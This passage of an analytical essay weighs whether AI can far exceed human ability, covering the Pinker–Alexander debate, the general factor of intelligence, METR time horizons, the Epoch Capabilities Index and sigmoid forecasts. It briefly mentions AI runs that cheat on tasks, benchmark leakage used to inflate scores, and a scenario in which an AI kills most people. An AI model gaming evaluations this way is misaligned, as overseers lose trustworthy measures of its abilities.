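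Together, the four steps make it very hard to maintain that machines can't far exceed human ability. They don't show when machines might do so. People could see from birds that heavy things can fly, but thousands of years passed before anyone built an aeroplane. The steps also don't show that language models, or anything else now in use, will lead to such machines.

### Pinker's mechanisms and Alexander's trend

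The fullest recent dispute about whether AI can far exceed human ability is between Steven Pinker, a psychologist whose advice on superintelligence was "don't build one", and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and offered written arguments instead.

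Pinker objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI, ending in "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied in October that the argument for superintelligence needs only the ordinary sense of the word "intelligent". He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass the human level. He notes that GPT-3 had trouble adding one trophy to two, and that an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.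 He also accuses Pinker of having underestimated each generation since 2019. He concedes that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

It is hard to deny that GPT-6 is more capable than GPT-3, but continued improvement doesn't guarantee that AI will reach a given level "at some point". The series ½, ¾, ⅞ rises forever and never reaches 1. The argument therefore depends on where the ceiling on AI ability lies. If we have no idea where it is, it would be a coincidence for it to lie in the narrow gap between today's best models and the best humans, and a bigger coincidence as that gap narrows. But not knowing where the ceiling is doesn't show that it is far above human ability. Someone who is unsure should give some weight to AI levelling off a little above human ability, which might or might not be enough to be dangerous.

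Pinker is right that knowledge of the world depends on observation and experiment, and some enthusiasts do forget this. A machine can't deduce how a new drug affects the liver if nobody has collected the relevant data. But human scientists face the same limit and have still learned a great deal. A machine could read everything they have published, draw conclusions they missed and choose better experiments. Some work, especially mathematics, needs no experiments. The need to wait for cells to grow and instruments to produce readings is a better argument that progress would be slow than that machine ability would stop near ours, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. The capability claim also requires only that AI be able to overpower us, not that it know everything.

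Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker points out that Alexander and his coauthors considered 2027 the most likely year when they published the scenario, and that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote. He acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later. A missed date would count against their view of how fast AI will advance, but it wouldn't show that such a machine is impossible.

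Pinker kept to his position on intelligence. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives him a point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir". Robbins also responds to Alexander's phrase "significantly smarter than humans" by asking, "Smarter at what?" Alexander's answer is in effect that AI would be smarter at more or less everything, because he thinks abilities rise together, and he supports this with evidence from people, animals and AI.

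### The general factor in people and animals

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have found the same pattern ever since and summarise it with a number called the general factor of intelligence, or *g*.

To find it, they give many people many tests and work out the correlation between each pair of tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They then look for the one weighted average of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. In the simplest case there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The best average then captures a share of the variation equal to

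(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

The general factor explains only 10% of the variance in scores on ten unrelated tests, but 46% if the correlations between the tests are all 0.4. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40–60% as the usual range for people. Different sets of tests also rank people almost identically on the general factor, with correlations above 0.95.

Krakauer separates this well-established statistical pattern from the theory, which is not well established, that a single capacity in the brain causes it. Spearman thought of *g* as something like mental energy, while his critic Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because they draw on many small processes, some of which they share. If Thomson was right, Pinker can accept *g* completely and still say that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms. Alexander notes that Pinker has written well about *g* in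 humans.

Many animals show something similar. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) reports that one factor accounts for 38–43% of the variation between mice on five learning tasks, and that most birds tested so far give comparable results. Song sparrows are an exception, with two factors. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, warns that the choice of tasks can change the result, and that a "general" factor can appear just because several tasks depend on learning by association.

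Those studies compare individuals of one species, but Alexander also cites comparisons between species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* cautions that abilities can correlate across species without depending on common mechanisms, so it compared individual tamarins instead. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts an experiment in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and far better on social ones. The experimenters took this as evidence against general intelligence. Alexander is surely right that chimpanzees are smarter than mice, but this doesn't mean that they have more of a single general ability.

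### Do AI abilities rise together?

Researchers have applied these methods to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations of recent models, in which the same model can appear at several effort settings.

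| Analysis | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four figures are higher than the usual range for humans. Zhu's benchmarks, which include tests of paid professional work as well as academic questions, have an average correlation of 0.79. The formula above gives 81% for that correlation, close to the 79% he found. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* likewise reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category.

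Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because both grow with age. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share of variation captured by one factor fell from 90% to 77%. In a similar test, Zhu's general factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, but the sample was too small to measure this drop precisely, with a plausible range from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. A strong general factor remained in both analyses.

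Alexander claims that later models are better across the board, and the time trend is direct evidence that they have been, so he doesn't really need it removed. Leaving it in would be more of a problem if he wanted to show that some single thing inside the models is growing, because the models learn from much the same text, most have similar designs, and companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac prefer to say that the tests measure achievement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* points out that a strong single factor may also mean that the benchmarks are too alike.

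Other analyses have found more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the disagreement between studies to changing populations of models and overly narrow sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline second component, which is high in models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. Krakauer found that the general factor captured only 64% of the variation among reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, down from 92% among the previous year's models. That change would be important if it held up, but the finding is based on four models.

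Zhu tested how much the extra factors matter by hiding each of four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the others. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Models therefore differ in more than one way, but a single number accounts for most of the variation.

These percentages don't measure how capable AI can become. The correlations behind them would not change if every model gained 30 points on every test. A general factor can be very strong in a group of weak models and absent in a group of superhuman specialists. The factor also ranks AIs only against each other. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to placing humans on the same scale, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

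### Uneven ability

Researchers call AI ability "jagged" when a system does very well on some inputs and fails on others that look no harder. This jaggedness is the best evidence for Pinker's description of intelligence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while scores for writing software have risen sharply. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, failing repeatedly at a chess endgame problem. It could have checked its answers with a chess program it had already loaded, but it never changed its approach. The paper attributes this to weak metacognition, a poor ability to monitor one's own thinking.

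*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) looks for the cause of uneven ability in networks small enough to study exactly. The networks were trained only on the final answers to a task that depends on a known intermediate calculation. They learned a patchy version of that calculation, which explained some of their failures on the task. Other failures remained even when a network had the exact intermediate result. So gaps in ability can come from the way a system learns, and a high average score can hide them.

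The examples of jaggedness keep changing, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* counts the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages, because leading models scored below 5% when it came out in 2025. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, lasted only until September 2026, according to the reader who raised it with Newport. *Cognitive Dark Matter* acknowledges that a new model might solve its chess example before the paper appears. Both sides can cite this pattern as support, because new weaknesses keep turning up, as Pinker would expect, but many of them have not lasted so far.

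A jagged system can also be far above human level on average and still lack an ability it needs. If overpowering humanity takes ten abilities and an AI excels at only nine, lacking the tenth may stop it, unless it can hire people or use tools to fill the gap. To use this against the capability claim, a sceptic would have to say which ability will stay missing. Household robotics is a reasonable candidate for the next few years, but human bodies prove that physical skill is possible, just as human brains prove that intelligence is.

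### Whether intelligence has to be a quantity

Brock makes the measurement objection more carefully than Pinker. A true quantity such as length is additive, meaning that a length is made up of smaller lengths. An IQ score only shows where a person stands relative to others. It has no zero, and someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

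*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes through the usual measures of AI capability and finds the same problem, since none has equal steps that represent equal gains in ability. A model that gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than one that gets 4.

Without a unit of intelligence, it is unclear what several claims about AI mean. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner ranked models as a preschooler, a schoolchild and a smart high schooler, then extended the trend to future models. The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad describes it, says machines will become "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people.

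The capability claim does not depend on having a unit for measuring intelligence. Diamond scratches everything else on the Mohs scale, and you can know this without knowing how much harder it is. Similarly, an advocate can predict that AI will beat the best humans at research, hacking, persuasion, strategy and whatever else would matter in a conflict, and each prediction can be tested by a contest. Reason's review objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, when an economist can understand markets without directing them. Treating prediction and action as separate abilities answers this objection. The review also claims that language models have no ability to act in the world, but this is out of date because companies now use them as agents.

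If advocates stop treating intelligence as a single quantity, their case becomes harder to make, because they need separate evidence for each ability. A breakthrough in mathematics would no longer be good evidence of coming breakthroughs in persuasion. Suppose that a dangerous AI needs four abilities, and that each has a 70% chance of reaching the necessary level by some date. The chance of getting all four is 70% if they always reach that level together, but only 24% if they are independent. The benchmark correlations suggest that the truth is nearer to 70% for the abilities that benchmarks cover, but they provide very little evidence about abilities that no benchmark covers, such as commanding an army.

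If intelligence is not one quantity, AI is less likely to become capable enough to threaten humanity by a given date, and to that extent the argument is a direct rebuttal. It doesn't come close to showing that machines can't far exceed us, and it matters less the later the date, since AI could still gain all the necessary abilities at different times.

### What an impossibility argument would have to identify

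To show that machines can never far exceed human ability, a sceptic would need to find a limit that meets four conditions:

- **It applies to every kind of machine.** In a 2022 letter, Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that larger GPT models would stop blundering, partly because they lacked a model of the world. Even if that had been right, it would have been a limit on one design.
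- **It lies close to the human level.** The speed of light limits all computers, but no one has shown that it stops them anywhere near what a brain can do.
- **It still holds when people copy the machine and speed it up.** If no single system could ever out-think the best human scientist, a million fast copies could still do more science than all of humanity.
- **It affects abilities that bring power.** A machine that never writes a great novel could still be dangerous.

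One candidate, from Reason's review, is computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible in this sense if no shortcut predicts its behaviour, so anyone who wants to know the outcome has to let it run and watch. The review argues that markets, societies and ecosystems are like this, so a superintelligence would face the same uncertainty as human planners. This argument meets the first condition, and for some tasks it may meet the second. But it would have to hold for nearly everything that matters in a contest between AI and humans, including designing weapons, finding software flaws and winning people over. People differ a lot in how well they do those things, which suggests that there is room to improve on the typical person, and AI has already found thousands of software flaws that human programmers missed.

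The remaining option is to reject step 1 and hold that human thought depends on something non-physical, or on physics that no machine can use. That would be a real impossibility argument if someone could support it. Anyone making it would also have to explain why the missing ingredient has not been necessary for Go, protein structures or the Riemann hypothesis, and which tasks will need it.

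## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities are rising

Even if machines can far exceed human ability, they might take a year or a century to do so. The best-known measure of how fast they are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives each system a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time.

### How METR builds a time horizon

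METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, working as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. The AI attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
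3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task, because a thousand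 people could do one each. METR's testers have about five years' experience on average but are new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a freelancer than for someone who knows the code.

### From seconds to days

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
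| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The later figures are much less precise than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The test suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

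The November update therefore used longer and harder tasks, but the times humans need for most of them are also estimates. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she decided that this was much too low. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though the two are only loosely comparable because the tasks changed.

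Estimates of the doubling time have fallen as newer models have been released. In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. That August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026, METR (2026) added tasks, re-estimated 14 models and still got 196 days for the whole period since 2019. But *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new data, reports a doubling time of about four months among models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months among those from 2025 alone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's figure was 3.6 months by November 2026, and that METR had separately estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as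 fast as before.

The table gives a rough check on the recent rate. The horizon grew from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27) in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have reached about 47 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the November result more loosely, as tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months.

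The 4.2 figure comes from joining two points that METR measured on different sets of tasks. The 3.6 figure comes from fitting a trend to many models, over a period that may not begin in March 2025. The change of tasks could explain the whole gap, since the two rates would agree if the best model of March 2025 had a horizon of 34 minutes on the new tasks instead of an hour. Horizons can differ by more than that between sets of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Its doubling time of 4.8 months is much closer to METR's.

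Estimating a doubling time from two points is even riskier when they are close together. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November would suggest a doubling time of nearly eight months, a sharp slowdown. But if Opus 4.6's true figure was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time is under four months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. An error that varied with task length would change the growth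 rate. For example, if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the growth. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test this.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the number at 37. An average of the raw scores would be useless, because old and new models rarely take the same tests and a test stops being informative once every model gets nearly full marks. Epoch instead gives each model a capability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It assumes that

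expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

With a slope of 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. Epoch then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for IQ. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale.

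According to *METR Time Horizons*, the index has also risen roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI looked for this acceleration in several measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

METR's and Epoch's measurements support each other less than they seem to, because both rely heavily on programming, a skill that companies have worked hard to improve in their models. Researchers also design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, so the tests change along with the models.

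### The problem of units

METR's chart curves steeply upwards, while Epoch's is close to a straight line, although both describe much the same models. Critics of AI measurement have pointed out that equal steps on either scale do not represent equal gains in ability. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR's time horizon grew by about seven hours, more than in all the years before. That release would count as more than half of all progress to date if ability were measured in hours of horizon, but as 1.3 of the 14 doublings since GPT-2 if it were measured in doublings.

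Doublings of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AIs than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from models crossing the easier range, but the growth since March 2025 can't be explained this way, because the best models had already passed it.

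Because AI ability has no equal units, we can't say that "AI is twice as capable as last year", and arguments about whether ability is growing exponentially are hard to interpret. We can still say that AI now completes about half of a set of 27-hour software tasks, because hours are equal units. The capability claim needs statements like this one, about what AI will be able to do and when.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

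METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Companies have improved their models most on this kind of work, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is easiest when success can be checked automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length and the data were rougher. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

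AI also does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. One study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

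For the November update, METR added a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a task on which every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to calculate a useful doubling time for judgement.

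Defenders of the trend can reply that AI is worse at messy tasks but improves at them just as fast. If horizons on real work are a tenth as long as METR's and also double every 3.6 months, they lag METR's by only a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers evidence against this reply from OpenAI's and Google's published results on how AI performs on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizon on that work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. The gap had also roughly tripled since June, so the horizon on real work was falling further behind the chart.

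Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam's reconstruction gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success by 1 September. METR's own measurement in November was at most 27 hours at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. If the 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of the 50% one, as METR once found for Opus 4.6, it was about two hours. That would be 7 times OpenAI's figure and 13 times Google's. Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

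A large gap remains after these corrections, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam's figures are the best reason to doubt that AI's usefulness in real work is growing as fast as the trend in METR's chart, although they cover only a few months at two companies.

### Reliability and leaked answers

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. (Cotra's 50% figure is 12 hours, probably because METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026.) Fitting METR's curve to Todd's two numbers gives a very gentle slope (*b* ≈ 0.53) and implies that the model succeeds at least 95% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes or less.

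That last figure probably understates the model's ability. According to METR's note on modelling, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fitted curve. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. At those limits, Opus 4.6 would have a 50% horizon of about nine hours and an 80% horizon of about two hours. METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% figures had recently risen faster, and some suspected measurement noise.

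How much reliability matters depends on whether someone can check the result. An AI that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is very useful if a computer can discard the other 99. But running a company's accounts is a poor use for an AI that makes a serious mistake one time in five.

Benchmarks can also overstate ability if the answers, or very similar tasks, get into a model's training data. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many others are public too, and that very few tasks cover some of the important lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all the tasks between two and four hours long, but there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's horizon just by training it on such contests.

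This would make the model better at hacking, which is a real and dangerous skill, but its longer time horizon would be a poor guide to its other abilities. Leakage explains one surprisingly high score better than it explains a seven-year trend. To produce the whole trend, leakage would have to get steadily worse even as METR replaced its tasks with new ones.

### Discoveries

A result that nobody had before can't have leaked into an AI's training data. The clearest example is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams cites as evidence of AI's progress. The proof's value as evidence doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks or on anyone's guess about how long a person would need. Mathematicians had looked for a proof since 1859, so it is also better evidence than any benchmark score that AI can help people do what the best of them couldn't do before. It is weaker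 evidence of AI's abilities in general, because proofs are ideally suited to checking by computer. A single proof also can't show how fast capabilities are rising, and a list of successes leaves out the problems on which AI failed.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, METR, August 2026) uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have increased the rate of discovery. Unlike a benchmark, this tests AI's effect on the world, but the counts can be hard to interpret. Reports of software flaws can rise because more people are looking, or because AI has made minor flaws easier to find. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add one to a count of theorems, the same as a result that took a student a month. A count could also stay flat because researchers were slow to start using a capable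 tool.

### What a measured trend can establish

Longer time horizons, higher benchmark scores and new proofs are very strong evidence that AI abilities are rising. Showing that later models are better doesn't require a scale with equal units. The evidence about speed is good for software tasks with checkable answers, where time horizons have doubled about every three to five months since 2024. Abilities at messy work are fairly clearly rising too, but may be rising much more slowly. These measurements alone don't show how long the trend will last, which depends on what is driving it.

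These measurements also can't show how far above human ability AI will go. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so it can't include tasks that no human could finish. A system with a horizon of 1,000 hours might have ideas beyond any human engineer, or it might just be a competent engineer that never loses track of a long project.

A longer time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show that AI could defeat humanity, because the tasks are self-contained and nobody in them is trying to stop the AI. A model that can build a complex program in a test environment might still fail to keep control of a power station once its owners notice and cut the connection.

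## Whether the rise in capabilities will continue

The most direct way to rebut the capability claim is to argue that progress will soon stop. Both sides agree that nothing can keep doubling forever, so the disagreement is about whether progress will level off before or after AI can overpower us.

### Why early data can't settle the shape of the curve

An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every equal period. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts out the same way, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. The total number of cases in an epidemic usually follows a sigmoid, because the infection runs out of people to infect. The most common version is the logistic curve:

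*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At that point the curve is at half its ceiling, so it has only one doubling left.

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential. If AI time horizons follow a logistic curve and double every four months at first, an exponential with the same early growth would be only 12.5% higher a year before the inflection point. Nobody could notice a difference that small, because METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

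The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Two logistic curves with the same early growth, one levelling off at 100 hours and the other at 10,000, differ by only about 35 seconds when a pure exponential would have reached one hour. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve, since small differences in the early data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing so far, but that would also be true if the inflection were a year away.

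*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, shows how much this matters for forecasts. Its author fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. The average forecasts were very different:

| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
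| Power law, slightly faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A commenter who works on METR's measurements replied that the exponential and the power law would fit better than the other two shapes if the data went back to 2019. The author then refitted all four to the longer record and still couldn't tell which fit best.

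The saturating curve will be tested fairly soon. A working month is about 167 hours, and METR's best figure in November 2026 was 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass one working month around September 2027.

The units can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Even if ability rose at a constant rate, time horizons would rise quickly as models crossed the easy range that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, then more slowly. Someone looking at the chart might mistake that change for the inflection.

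### Two sigmoids from February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

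Part of the reason may be how each group measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. By that measure, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds about 2,000 times as much to the total error as getting GPT-2's two-second horizon wrong by a factor of ten. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole shape of their curve. Progress in 2025 was mostly at horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks of that length.

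The logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because METR chose its curve to minimise a different quantity and both groups tested their curves on the data they had used to fit them.

Their second model treats ability as a product of two technologies:

*h* = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

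Base ability comes mainly from a model's size and training data. Reasoning ability comes from training the model to work through problems in steps, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, and the *γ* values set how much each contributes to the combined curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

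Ge and colleagues also prove that if several technologies multiply together and level off one after another, their product grows exponentially at first, slows each time one of them levels off, and stops growing after the last. For example, if each of three technologies doubles total ability once a year, the total doubles three times a year at first, then twice, then once as they level off. A smooth exponential can therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and in that case it continues only if new ones arrive as fast as the gains from old ones run out. One real case is the aeroplane, where jets replaced propellers and each design had its own limit.

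The number of breakthroughs left doesn't follow from the theorem, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They describe their model as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, repeats that aim but has a more confident title, with the claim that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

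### What later models did

The first sigmoid failed on 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on the preprint, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart at about 12 hours. The sigmoid's inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling, was 6 June 2025. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes in August, so a curve that fitted both was between those values on 6 June, and its ceiling was between two and about four and a half hours. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

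This result doesn't depend entirely on METR's curve-fitting. According to Cotra, the test included 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably, which would be very surprising if AI were levelling off at four and a half hours. METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

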